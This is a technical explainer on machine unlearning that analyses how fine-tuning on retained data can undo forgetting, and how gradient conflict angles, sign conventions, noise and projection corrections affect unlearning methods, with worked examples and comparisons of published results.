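# Correcting fine-tuning updates that conflict with unlearning: angle thresholds, gradient projection and averaging

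## Why a step on retained data can undo forgetting

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular training examples from a model already trained on them. One reason to do this is privacy law. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask a company to erase their data. Other reasons include copyright claims and mislabeled or poisoned examples that engineers find only after training. Deleting the records alone does little, because their influence remains in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs.

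The *forget set* contains the examples the model must forget, and the *retain set* contains the rest of the training data. The simplest way to forget is to train a new model from scratch on the retain set alone. This *retrained model* is the standard for judging faster methods, which were developed because retraining takes so long. In *CUFG* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), retraining a small image classifier took 84 minutes, while adjusting the old one took about 4 minutes.

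*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) aims to make the model perform as badly as possible on the forget set, which makes sense for offensive content or social bias. For privacy, the goal is instead to match the retrained model, and the usual metrics are based on that goal.

### Descent, ascent and fine-tuning

A *loss* is a number that measures how wrong a model's predictions are on some data. Its *gradient* is a vector with one entry per weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, over and over:

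$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $g$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the step size. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples. The gradient of the loss is $g_r$ on retained data and $g_f$ on the forget set. Subtracting $g_r$ makes the model better on retained data, and subtracting $g_f$ would teach it the forget set again.

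One way to forget is therefore gradient ascent, which adds $\eta g_f$ to the weights. This is the same as subtracting $\eta u$, where $u = -g_f$ is the *unlearning direction*. Gradient ascent has no built-in stopping point. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) tried ascent on a small network under many settings, with and without added descent steps on retained data. Most runs either barely changed the model or broke it.

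The gentler alternative is *fine-tuning*, which continues ordinary training of the original model on the retain set. Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train on new material, and fine-tuning relies on this tendency to remove what the model learned from the forget set.

### How much fine-tuning forgets

Four metrics are standard for image classifiers. *Forget-set error*, which papers call "unlearning accuracy", is the share of the forget set that the model misclassifies. *Retain accuracy* is the share of retained images it classifies correctly, and *test accuracy* is the same measure for images that were never in the training data. The fourth metric comes from a *membership inference attack*, an attempt to infer from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. Miao and colleagues train a separate classifier to distinguish retained images from test images.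 The score is the share of the forget set that this classifier labels as never seen.

None of these numbers means much alone. What counts is the distance from the retrained model, and the *average gap* is the mean of the four absolute differences. Miao and colleagues removed a random 10 percent of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, from a network called ResNet-18:

| Metric | Retrained model | Plain fine-tuning | Difference |
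|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-set error | 8.04% | 1.96% | 6.08 |
| Retain accuracy | 100.00% | 99.44% | 0.56 |
| Test accuracy | 91.39% | 92.93% | 1.54 |
| Membership inference score | 16.60% | 5.20% | 11.40 |
| Average gap | | | 4.90 |

The target forget-set error is only 8.04 percent because the forgotten images are a random sample. The retrained model has never seen them, so it should classify them about as accurately as the test images. A method that raised forget-set error to 50 percent here would overshoot the target. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show that, for a random forget set of $n$ examples, the probability that the retrained model's forget accuracy and test accuracy differ by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $2\exp(-2n\epsilon^2)$. With 5,000 images, the probability of a difference of two percentage points or more is below 4 percent. In the table, the two accuracies are 91.96 and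 91.39 percent.

Fine-tuning forgets too little. It misclassifies only a quarter as many forget-set images as the retrained model does, and its slightly higher test accuracy probably also reflects information it retains from them. The membership score also suggests too little forgetting, but the attack is crude. It labels 83 percent of the forget set as training data even for the retrained model, which never saw those images. The membership score accounts for more than half of the average gap.

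The shortfall grows in harder settings. With half of CIFAR-10 forgotten, fine-tuning reached 0.98 percent error on the forgotten images, against 11.91 percent for the retrained model. With 10 percent of CIFAR-100 forgotten, which has a hundred classes, fine-tuning reached 2.47 percent and the retrained model 22.73 percent. When the forget set was an entire class, the retrained model got every forgotten image wrong because it had not been trained on that class, while fine-tuning got 31.85 percent wrong. *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) reports only 8.36 percent for fine-tuning in its own test of class removal.

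A much more demanding test gives the same result. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) repeatedly train a model on a random half of some candidate batches, unlearn that half, and then guess from the resulting model which batches were used. After good unlearning, the guesses should be little better than chance. They convert the success rate into a lower bound on $\varepsilon$, where $e^\varepsilon$ is the largest factor by which the probability of any outcome may differ between the unlearned and the retrained model. The bounds were very small for methods with a mathematical guarantee, but frequently exceeded 50 for methods without one, which include fine-tuning. The auditor has unusual advantages, such as knowing the model's initial weights, but bounds that large are still strong evidence of incomplete unlearning.

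*Challenging Forgets* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a counterexample, also with a random 10 percent of CIFAR-10 removed from a ResNet-18. Fine-tuning reached 5.08 percent forget-set error, against 5.28 for the retrained model. But test accuracy was 91.02 percent, against 94.38 for the retrained model, and retain accuracy was 2.5 points lower too, so some of the forget-set error is presumably general damage. Still, the result shows that the weakness of fine-tuning depends on the settings. It also depends on the examples, since *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* (2025) finds that harder forget sets take more fine-tuning steps to forget.

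### Too little movement, or movement the wrong way

Two different mechanisms can produce this weakness, and a correction to the direction of the step addresses only one of them.

First, fine-tuning on the retained data hardly moves the model. A large network can fit its whole training set, and once it fits the retained data perfectly, fine-tuning has nothing left to improve. Ding and colleagues prove this for a linear model with more weights than examples. Fine-tuning finds the nearest weights that fit the retained data. The original weights already fit it, so they don't change, and the loss on the forget set stays at zero. This holds whether or not the two sets share features. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) shows more generally that the gradients on both sets vanish at a perfect fit, so methods that only combine these gradients do nothing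 beyond any random noise they add. Real classifiers never quite reach zero loss, so their gradients are small but not zero. Rotating a step doesn't make it larger, so the model still hardly moves.

The second mechanism is conflict: the model moves, and the movement makes it better on the forget set. A short calculation shows when this happens. If the weights change by a small vector $\Delta$, any smooth loss $L$ with gradient $g$ changes by approximately $g \cdot \Delta$, the dot product of the two vectors (multiply matching entries and add up). This is the *first-order change*. A fine-tuning step has $\Delta = -\eta g_r$, so the two losses change by

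$$\Delta L_r \approx -\eta\,\|g_r\|^2, \qquad \Delta L_f \approx -\eta\; g_f \cdot g_r = -\eta\,\|g_f\|\,\|g_r\|\cos\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the *conflict angle* between the two gradients. The retain loss always falls. The forget loss falls when $\alpha$ is below 90 degrees and rises when it is above. At exactly 90 degrees the step leaves it alone, to this order.

The dot product is symmetric, so each update works against the other. Gradient ascent on the forget set, with $\Delta = +\eta g_f$, raises the retain loss by $\eta\, g_f \cdot g_r$, the same amount by which fine-tuning lowers the forget loss.

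Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Can It Be?*, bound the approximation's error for the loss that the step is descending. Relative to the first-order term, the error is at most half the learning rate times the largest curvature of the loss. They put that curvature below 200 for typical networks, so the error is under 1 percent at their learning rate of 0.0001. Miao and colleagues fine-tuned at 0.01, where the bound is 100 percent and does not guarantee that the approximation is accurate, though the actual error may be far smaller. The approximation can be less reliable for the forget loss near 90 degrees, because the first-order term shrinks toward zero there and the curvature term may not.

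### Why the two gradients line up

Suppose the retained and forgotten sets both contain pictures of cats. Pictures from the two sets activate many of the same internal features, such as those for ears and fur. A step on retained data that strengthens the link between those features and the label "cat" therefore helps the model classify pictures from both sets.

The last layer of a classifier shows this exactly. For one example, let $h$ be the vector of features that enters the layer, and let $e$ be the prediction error, meaning the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. The dot product of two examples' gradients in that layer is then

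$$(e_f \cdot e_r)\,(h_f \cdot h_r)$$

If the model puts slightly too little probability on "cat" for both cat pictures, the two errors point in the same direction. Their features also overlap, so both factors are positive and a step on one picture lowers the loss on the other. If the model slightly confuses a cat and a dog with each other, the errors point in opposite directions, and a step on the dog can raise the cat's loss. This may be part of why fine-tuning forgets a whole class more easily than a random sample.

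Chen and colleagues tested the link between similarity and conflict on CIFAR-10. They began with a forget set from a single class and replaced more and more of it with images that resembled the retained data. The dot product of the two gradients had a correlation of about 0.99 with the share of replaced images. Fine-tuning lowered the forget loss when the sets were similar, as expected, but also when the forget set was a whole class. The second result would not be expected from the last-layer argument alone, and it seems at odds with the 31.85 percent error that Miao and colleagues found. The hundredfold difference in learning rates may matter, and so may the earlier layers, which different classes share.

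The overlap is rarely even across the retain set. Cheng and colleagues separate the retained examples closest to the forget set, such as other subclasses of the same broad category, from the rest. They observe that reducing the loss on these close examples also reduces it on similar forgotten examples. Conversely, *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) shows that when a method assigns random labels to the forget set, it does the most damage to retained points close to that set. Fine-tuning on retained data afterwards does not remove the directions that the forget set introduced.

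Fine-tuning a language model after the unlearning run can also bring forgotten content back, even when the new data is harmless and excludes the target text, as *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes.

### A worked example, and the choices it raises

Take a model with only two weights, and let

$$g_f = (4, 0), \qquad g_r = (3, 4)$$

The forget and retain gradients have lengths 4 and 5 and their dot product is 12, so $\cos\alpha = 12/20 = 0.6$ and the conflict angle is 53.1 degrees. A plain fine-tuning step moves the weights by $-\eta\,(3,4)$. To first order, the retain loss falls by $25\eta$, as intended, but the forget loss also falls by $12\eta$, which works against the unlearning. With a learning rate of 0.01, the losses fall by 0.25 and 0.12. A pure ascent step on the forget loss would raise it by $16\eta$ and the retain loss by $12\eta$.

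All of the harm comes from the first coordinate, the only one that affects the forget loss here. Moving along the second coordinate improves performance on the retained data without affecting forgetting. Real gradients have millions of entries, and the two effects don't line up with separate coordinates, but for any two vectors, one can still be split into a part that harms forgetting and a part that doesn't affect it.

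A method that corrects the conflict between unlearning and training on retained data has to choose which update to change. The obvious choice is the retain gradient, since its step lowers the forget loss. If the method also takes gradient ascent steps on the forget data, it could instead change those steps to protect the retained data, or change both updates.

Any angle below 90 degrees means some conflict, but at 88 degrees the conflict is very small, so a method may correct the step only when the angle is below a chosen *angle threshold* $\gamma$. In the example, a threshold of 60 degrees would trigger a correction, while one of 45 degrees would leave the step unchanged.

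The hardest choice is how large to make the correction. One can cancel only the $-12\eta$, or require the forget loss to rise by a set amount, which usually further reduces the $25\eta$ of progress on retained data. A larger correction is not always better, because part of what the model learns from a conflicting step is also learned by the retrained model. The retrained model in the table classified 92 percent of the forgotten images correctly without training on any of them, because it had learned from the retained images what such things look like. The angle between the gradients does not distinguish this shared learning from memorization of the forgotten images themselves.

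## Measuring the angle between the two gradients

To detect a conflict, a program computes the retain and forget gradients at the current weights. It joins each gradient's entries from all layers into one long vector and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\cos\alpha = \frac{g_r \cdot g_f}{\|g_r\|\,\|g_f\|}$$

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. It does not depend on their lengths, so the angle alone does not determine the harm. If both gradients double in length at the same angle, a fine-tuning step lowers the forget loss four times as much.

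### Two sign conventions

Researchers differ in what they call the forget gradient. Miao and colleagues use $g_f$, the gradient of the ordinary loss, so an acute angle means conflict. *Go Beyond Your Means* (Shamsian, Shaar and colleagues, 2025) also uses ordinary losses. Its method, OrthoGrad, makes the forgetting update perpendicular to the gradients of individual retained examples.

Others define an unlearning loss for the model to minimize and use its gradient instead. For gradient ascent, this loss is the negative of the ordinary loss, so its gradient is $u = -g_f$. This flips the sign of the cosine and turns an angle of $\alpha$ into $180° - \alpha$, so an obtuse angle means conflict. *GRU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this convention in a method that projects a language model's forgetting update. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (Xiao,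 Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses it, as does *AIM* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) for a model that answers questions about images.

*GDR-GMA* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which projects both updates, mixes the two conventions. It defines both gradients from ordinary losses but defines conflict as a negative cosine. Taken literally, this rule would correct harmless steps and miss harmful ones. The rule makes sense if the two vectors are the updates themselves, $+g_f$ and $-g_r$. Lin, Zhang and colleagues probably used the updates in their experiments, since they found frequent conflict on CIFAR-10, where Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning lowers the forget loss.

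The last column of the table shows the 53.1-degree conflict from the worked example, with $g_f = (4,0)$ and $g_r = (3,4)$, in each convention.

| Source | Forget-side gradient | Angle in a conflict | 53.1° appears as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Ordinary loss | Acute | 53.1° |
| Shamsian and colleagues | Ordinary loss | Acute | 53.1° |
| Wang and colleagues | Unlearning loss | Obtuse | 126.9° for gradient ascent |
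| Xiao and colleagues | Unlearning loss | Obtuse | 126.9° for gradient ascent |
| Lee and colleagues | Unlearning loss that matches image features to a target | Obtuse | No exact equivalent |
| *GDR-GMA* | Ordinary loss, as printed | Obtuse | 126.9° if one sign is flipped |

The 180-degree rule is exact only for gradient ascent. Negative preference optimization (NPO), a gentler unlearning loss that Wang and colleagues also test, weights each example separately, so its gradient over a batch is not exactly $-g_f$. The gradient differs more from $-g_f$ when the unlearning loss already includes the retain loss. In the worked example, the gradient of such a combined loss is $u + g_r = (-1, 4)$, at 51 degrees to $g_r$. A test for obtuse angles detects no conflict because the combined step lowers the retain loss, even though the two ordinary losses conflict just as much as before.

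### What a sign error does

A program that computes $u$ but applies the rule for $g_f$ corrects a step only when the cosine is positive. In the worked example the cosine is −0.6, so the program makes no correction and the step lowers the forget loss by $12\eta$.

If the retain gradient is instead $(-3, 4)$, a plain step raises the forget loss by $12\eta$ and lowers the retain loss by $25\eta$, so it serves both goals. The program gets +0.6 and removes the first coordinate, which makes the step worse for both goals. The remaining step, along $(0, 4)$, leaves the forget loss unchanged and lowers the retain loss by only $16\eta$.

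An error in the correction itself can do more damage. Miao and colleagues replace a conflicting retain gradient with half the sum of $g_r$ and $u$. In the worked example, this gives $(-0.5, 2)$, which raises the forget loss by $2\eta$. If the program adds $g_f$ instead of $u$, the result is $(3.5, 2)$, which lowers the forget loss by $14\eta$, more than the uncorrected step did. The retain loss still falls by $18.5\eta$, so accuracy on retained data would not reveal the error.

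Projection is less sensitive to this kind of sign error, because the component of one vector along another stays the same when the second vector is reversed. The error affects only the decision to project. A simple test can catch it by taking one small fine-tuning step on a copy of the model and measuring the loss on the whole forget set. If the loss falls, the program should report a conflict.

### Estimating the gradients

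Computing the exact gradients requires a full pass over both datasets at every step, which is too slow, so each method approximates them. The approximations differ in how noisy and outdated they are.

In the pseudocode of Miao and colleagues, the program averages the gradient over the whole forget set at the start of each epoch (one pass through the retain set), then compares this average with the gradient of every retained batch in that epoch. The average has no sampling noise, but it becomes outdated as the weights change. They write that it should be updated in real time, but with 5,000 forgotten images and retained batches of 256, updating it for every batch would mean processing about 20 forgotten images for every retained one. Even with one update per epoch, their full method took 5.44 minutes, against 4.13 for plain fine-tuning.

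**Paired minibatches.** Xiao and colleagues draw one batch from each set at every step and compute both gradients at the same weights, so neither is outdated, but both are noisy. Xiao and colleagues also call the retain gradient an imperfect estimator, and larger batches only partly fix this. In one test, their retain set is Wikipedia text, which stands in for everything else the model should keep. If that text leaves out some ability, averaging over more of it won't reveal a conflict with that ability.

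**A moving average.** Wang and colleagues reduce the noise in the retain gradient by combining it with earlier ones:

$$\bar g_r \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,\bar g_r + \beta\, g_r$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight of the newest batch (they call it $\gamma$, but it is unrelated to the angle threshold). If the true gradient stayed constant, $\beta = 0.1$ would eventually reduce noise as much as averaging 19 batches, or about 600 examples at their batch size of 32. But the averaged gradients have a mean age of nine steps, and the model has changed since they were computed.

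They search twelve values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.99. The best value should depend on the length of the run. Their runs on WMDP, a benchmark of questions about hazardous knowledge, last only 20 steps, so $\beta = 0.01$ gives all the batches so far nearly equal weight. The moving average starts at zero, so its norm is too small at first, but this does not affect the cosine. The unlearning gradient still comes from a single batch.

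**A bank of stored gradients.** A step on retained data may be harmless for the current batch of forgotten images but conflict with others. *GDR-GMA* therefore compares the retain gradient with the gradient of each forgotten image separately, and averages those that conflict with it. Recomputing every image's gradient at each step is very slow, so the method keeps a bank of the gradients from the previous epoch.

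With 20 percent of CIFAR-10 forgotten, the bank cut the run time on a ResNet-18 from 102.32 to 1.40 minutes, while the average gap rose only from 2.01 to 2.04. Retraining took 28.53 minutes, so without the bank the method was slower than retraining. With half of the data forgotten, the time fell from 122.42 to 2.12 minutes and the gap from 2.31 to 2.17. Both changes in the gap are small compared with the variation between runs, since test accuracy alone had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points.

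The stored gradients are somewhat outdated. Early in the run, the cosine between an image's gradients in adjacent epochs was about 0.6 to 0.8, and some conflicts remained after the correction. These conflicts disappeared after a few epochs, as the gradients changed more slowly. Memory is a bigger obstacle. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so storing 10,000 full gradients at 32-bit precision takes more than 400 gigabytes. A language model with billions of weights would need a much more compact bank.

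Averaging the gradients of retained examples can also hide conflicts. If two retained examples have gradients $(3,4)$ and $(-3,4)$, their average is $(0,4)$, which is perpendicular to $g_f = (4,0)$ and so shows no conflict. However, an ascent step on the forget set would raise the loss on the first example and lower it on the second.

Shamsian and colleagues tested both approaches on Whisper-Tiny, a speech-recognition model that had to forget one speaker. With the average retain gradient, the model got 29.4 percent of the words in the test recordings wrong, with a standard deviation of 14.1 points across five speakers. With individual gradients, the error was 26.9 percent and the standard deviation was 0.6 points. The difference was smaller on CIFAR-10, where using individual gradients raised test accuracy from 70.1 to 71.8 percent. Part of the benefit may come from the correction itself,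 since a step perpendicular to every example's gradient is more restricted than one perpendicular to their average.

### How noise pushes the angle toward 90 degrees

The gradient of a random batch equals the true gradient plus sampling noise. In a space with millions of dimensions, independent noise vectors tend to be almost perpendicular to the true gradients and to each other. The noise therefore changes the dot product very little, but it makes the vectors longer. If the noise is $k$ times as long as the true gradient, the Pythagorean theorem gives a total length of $\sqrt{1+k^2}$ times the original. The measured cosine is then approximately

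$$\cos\alpha_{\text{measured}} \approx \frac{\cos\alpha}{\sqrt{1+k_r^2}\,\sqrt{1+k_f^2}}$$

where $k_r$ and $k_f$ are the noise ratios of the retain and forget gradients. If both are 3, the denominator is 10. A true cosine of 0.6 then appears as 0.06, and a conflict angle of 53 degrees as 87. If only the retain gradient is noisy, the cosine appears as 0.19 and the angle as 79 degrees. Obtuse angles shrink toward 90 degrees in the same way.

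The noise ratio falls with the square root of the batch size. The next table assumes a ratio of 3 at a batch size of 32 and a true conflict angle of 53.1 degrees:

| Batch size | Noise ratio | Measured angle, both gradients noisy | Measured angle, only retain gradient noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 3 | 86.6° | 79.1° |
| 128 | 1.5 | 79.4° | 70.6° |
| 512 | 0.75 | 67.4° | 61.3° |
| 2,048 | 0.375 | 58.3° | 55.8° |

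The effect of an angle threshold therefore depends on the batch size. Suppose the program uses a full average for the forget gradient and corrects steps when the angle is below 75 degrees. It would typically leave this conflict alone with retained batches of 32 but correct it with batches of 128. Using a paper's threshold with a different batch size is therefore similar to changing the threshold.

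A threshold of exactly 90 degrees avoids this problem because noise does not change the sign of the cosine on average, though it can on a single step. If the noise is spread over about 1,000 independent directions, the measured cosine varies by about 0.03 from step to step. When both noise ratios are 3, a true cosine of 0.1 appears as 0.01, so the sign would be wrong on more than a third of the steps.

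Reducing noise in only one of the gradients has limited benefit. A moving average with $\beta = 0.1$ could lower the retain gradient's noise ratio from 3 to about 0.7. If the forget gradient still has a ratio of 3, the 53-degree conflict would appear as 81 degrees. Outdated gradients have a similar effect. If a stored gradient has a cosine of 0.7 with the current one, and the change between them is unrelated to the retain gradient, a true cosine of 0.6 appears as 0.42, or 65 degrees.

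Comparing gradients from batches of the same kind gives an estimate of the noise, which can then be corrected for. Two independent retained batches, measured at the same weights, have the same true gradient, so the cosine between their measured gradients is about $1/(1+k_r^2)$. The same method works for two forgotten batches. Dividing the measured cosine between the retained and forgotten gradients by the square root of the product of these two values recovers the true cosine. With noise ratios of 3, both values are 0.1, and $0.06/\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.1} = 0.6$. Statisticians call this a correction for attenuation. It becomes unreliable when the two values are close to zero, so it is better suited to an average over many steps than to a decision about one step.

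### Conflicts measured so far

Few researchers have published numerical values for the angle. The table gives each result in its original convention and, where one exists, the equivalent conflict angle between ordinary losses.

| Source | Model and data | Convention | Cosine | Conflict angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Zephyr-7B-beta, WMDP cybersecurity | Unlearning loss | −0.40 without correction, −0.52 and −0.35 with two corrections | 66°, 59° and 70° |
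| Lee and colleagues | Image encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B, MLLMU-Bench, 15% of identities forgotten | Unlearning loss | About −0.12, averaged over layers | Roughly 83° |
| Wang and colleagues | Language model, TOFU, 5% forgotten | Unlearning loss | Drops sharply during the run | Falls |
| Shamsian and colleagues | ResNet-18, ImageNet | Ordinary loss | "Consistently non-zero" | Not stated |

The gradients conflicted most in the run that used PCGrad, which projects away the conflicting part of the forgetting update. That run averaged −0.52 over 100 steps, while the run without any correction averaged −0.40, so correcting every step with PCGrad did not make the gradients conflict less later on. They conflicted least, averaging −0.35, in the run that used SAGO, a new method. Xiao and colleagues, who propose it, suggest that SAGO reshapes the parameter space to reduce conflict. That is possible, but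 the three runs pass through different weights, and the averages come without any measure of how much they vary between runs.

These cosines are too large in magnitude to come from very noisy gradients. With noise ratios of 3 on both sides, even exactly opposite gradients would have a measured cosine of only −0.1. A value of −0.40 means the ratios, if equal, were at most about 1.2. The conflict is surprisingly strong, given that text about hacking and general Wikipedia text have little content in common. A likely reason is that both gradients affect general language ability, which Xiao and colleagues also mention as a problem with forget gradients.

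Lee and colleagues measured a weaker conflict (−0.12) at the first update step, and it was stronger in the later layers. Noise probably explains little of the low magnitude. Although gradients from single images are normally noisy, theirs were similar across the forgotten images and across the retained images. A bigger problem is that they don't define the loss behind the retain gradients. The obvious candidate is the change in image features since the start, but its gradient is zero at the first step, so their value is hard to compare with the others.

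TOFU consists of questions and answers about 200 fictional authors. Wang and colleagues plotted the cosine while a model unlearned 5 percent of this data by gradient ascent or NPO. With both methods, the cosine dropped sharply, meaning the conflict grew, and the retain loss rose. With their correction, both curves remained stable. Damage to the model may cause some of the growing conflict, because once ascent has made the model worse at everything, a step that repairs it on retained data will also repair it on forgotten data.

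The ImageNet curves cover forgetting a class and forgetting random images. The non-zero cosines show that the two gradients are not perpendicular, so one has a component along the other that a projection can remove. Shamsian and colleagues argue that these cosines show the gradients are not highly aligned, but this does not follow, since highly aligned gradients also have a non-zero cosine, such as 0.95.

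None of these measurements comes from plain fine-tuning on retained data, but theory gives some guidance about its first step. If ordinary training has reached an exact minimum of the loss, the gradients of all training examples add up to zero. The full retain and forget gradients then point in opposite directions, unless both are zero, so the first fine-tuning step raises the forget loss.

Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, changes this. At the minimum, the combined gradient of the training examples balances the penalty, so both sets can pull the weights in the same direction. If this shared pull is stronger than the difference between the sets, the conflict angle is acute from the start. Stopping training before the minimum can have the same effect, because further learning would still improve the model on both sets. Either effect could explain the conflict Chen and colleagues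 found on CIFAR-10.

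## Projecting the retained-data update

Once a program has found a conflict, the mildest correction is the smallest change to the retain gradient that stops the step from lowering the forget loss. Let $v$ be the corrected vector. The weights move by $-\eta v$, so the forget loss changes by about $-\eta\, g_f \cdot v$, and the program has to solve

$$\min_v \|v - g_r\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_f \cdot v \le 0$$

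If $g_f \cdot g_r$ is zero or negative, $g_r$ already meets the condition and stays as it is. Otherwise the program must subtract some vector $w$ with $g_f \cdot w \ge g_f \cdot g_r$. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so $w$ must be at least $g_f \cdot g_r / \|g_f\|$ long. The only vector of that length that meets the condition points along $g_f$, and subtracting it gives

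$$v = g_r - \frac{g_r \cdot g_f}{\|g_f\|^2}\, g_f$$

This *projection* removes the part of the retain gradient that lies along the forget gradient and keeps the part perpendicular to $g_f$. In the worked example, with $g_f = (4,0)$ and $g_r = (3,4)$, subtracting $\tfrac{12}{16}(4,0) = (3,0)$ from $g_r$ leaves $(0,4)$. To first order, the forget loss stays level, and the retain loss falls by $16\eta$ instead of $25\eta$.

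```
g_f = gradient of the ordinary loss on the forget set
g_r = gradient of the ordinary loss on a retained batch
d = dot(g_r, g_f)
if d > 0:
    g_r = g_r - (d / dot(g_f, g_f)) * g_f
weights = weights - learning_rate * g_r
```

The formula comes from continual learning, in which a network learns several tasks in turn and should still perform well on the earlier ones. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017) introduced replacing the gradient with the closest one that does not raise the loss on any earlier task. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (2018) replaced the separate constraints with a single one on the average loss, which takes much less computation, and *Gradient Episodic Memory with a Soft Constraint for Continual Learning* (2020) gives the closed form. These methods apply the correction at obtuse angles because the protected loss must not rise, whereas unlearning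 applies it at acute angles because the forget loss must not fall.

Projection is also a weighted sum. Since $u = -g_f$, the corrected vector equals $g_r + \lambda u$ with $\lambda = g_r \cdot g_f / \|g_f\|^2$, which is 0.75 in the example. Unlike in an ordinary weighted sum, the program recomputes the weight at every step and sets it to zero when there is no conflict.

### How much progress survives

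The retain loss falls by $\eta\, g_r \cdot v$. Inserting the formula for $v$ gives

$$g_r \cdot v = \|g_r\|^2 - \frac{(g_r \cdot g_f)^2}{\|g_f\|^2} = \|g_r\|^2\,(1 - \cos^2\alpha) = \|g_r\|^2 \sin^2\alpha$$

The share of retain progress that survives is therefore the squared sine of the conflict angle. In the example, the cosine is 0.6, so the share is $1 - 0.36 = 0.64$, or 16 of 25. The step's length is multiplied by the sine, so it falls from 5 to 4. Some methods rescale the step to its original length. This does no first-order harm to unlearning because the direction is still perpendicular to $g_f$, and the surviving share becomes the sine rather than its square.

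| Conflict angle | Retain progress left | After restoring the step's length |
|---|---|---|
| 80° | 97% | 98% |
| 60° | 75% | 87% |
| 53.1° | 64% | 80% |
| 45° | 50% | 71% |
| 30° | 25% | 50% |
| 10° | 3% | 17% |

Projection removes little of the progress on the retained data when the conflict is mild. At the cosine of −0.40 that Xiao and colleagues measured between the retain gradient and the gradient of an unlearning loss, it would keep 84 percent. But as the two gradients align, the step shrinks to zero and training on the retained data stops. Restoring the step's length helps less than the last column suggests, because it also amplifies any sampling noise. At 10 degrees, the program multiplies everything that remains by almost six.

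The share of retain progress that projection gives up depends only on the angle between the gradients, while the drop in forget loss it prevents also depends on the length of the forget gradient. If $g_f$ were $(0.04, 0)$ instead of $(4, 0)$, an uncorrected step would lower the forget loss by only $0.12\eta$, but projection would still give up $9\eta$ of retain progress. The forget gradient can realistically be this small at the beginning of a run, when the model still fits the forget set almost perfectly.

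Noise in the forget gradient weakens the protection. If the noise is $k$ times as long as the true gradient and unrelated to $g_r$, projecting off the noisy vector cancels only about $1/(1+k^2)$ of the true conflict. With $k = 3$, that is a tenth, so in the example the loss on the whole forget set would still fall by $10.8\eta$, compared with $12\eta$ without projection. The corrected step would be exactly perpendicular to the gradient of the sampled batch, so a check on that batch would not reveal the problem. Averaging the forget gradient over the whole forget set, or at least a large batch, matters more for projection than for detecting the conflict.

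### Why projection cannot start the forgetting

A projected step leaves the forget loss unchanged to first order. If the program starts from the original model, where the forget loss is low, projection helps to keep it low. The loss can rise only through curvature or through steps that would not have lowered it anyway, which the program leaves unchanged. *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) raises a similar objection to the original method, which uses the stored data only to limit the step when it could also train on them. Projection is therefore best suited to a recovery stage, after another method has done the forgetting. The alternative is to add a forgetting term or to require the forget loss to rise at each step.

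Even in a recovery stage, holding the forget loss constant is right only if the loss is already at the right value. If the unlearning stage overshot, ordinary fine-tuning would repair some of the excess, but projection blocks this repair too.

Curvature also limits how long the protection lasts. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, study fine-tuning that begins perpendicular to the few directions on which a model's safety training depends. Under their assumptions, curvature bends the path into those directions. The distance moved along them grows with the square of training time, and the damage with the fourth power. The theorem covers ordinary training after a perpendicular start, without further projection. Recomputing the protected gradient and projecting again at every step can counter the drift, but measuring the gradient only once may miss directions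 that become important later.

### Protecting the current forget gradient

The vector to protect can be chosen separately from the formula. The derivation above uses the current forget gradient, and *BLUR* (Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues, 2025) does nearly the same for language models. It makes the retain gradient perpendicular to the current gradient of an unlearning loss, then adds that unlearning gradient with a fixed weight. Unlike the pseudocode, its formula removes the shared component even when that component would help the model forget, so the speed of forgetting depends only on the added term.

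The baseline was a plain weighted sum of the same two losses, with NPO as the unlearning loss. On TOFU, with 10 percent of the fictional authors forgotten, projection raised a score for similarity to the retrained model from 0.08 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect, and a score for general usefulness from 0.51 to 0.55. The retrained model scored 0.59 for usefulness. On a benchmark of news articles, the model trained with projection answered fewer questions about forgotten articles (29.0 percent instead of 43.9) and more about retained ones (46.7 percent instead of 37.5). But its privacy score, which has a target of zero, was 109.5, practically the same as without projection.

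These gains are large, but they don't isolate the effect of projection. In the worked example, the weighted sum $g_r + u$ is $(-1,4)$, which raises the forget loss by $4\eta$. Projecting first and then adding $u$ gives $(-4,4)$, which raises it by $16\eta$. Projection increases the effective weight on forgetting from 1 to 1.75, so a weighted sum with a larger fixed weight might produce part of the improvement.

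### Protecting the distance from the original weights

If the forgotten data is no longer available during recovery, the program cannot compute a forget gradient. The recovery stage of FedOSD, a method from *Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), doesn't need one. FedOSD is for federated learning, in which several clients, such as hospitals, train a shared model without sending their data to the central server. When a client leaves, the method first unlearns that client's data. The other clients then continue training to repair the damage, but Pan and colleagues noticed that this training often moves the model back toward its original weights and restores what it had forgotten.

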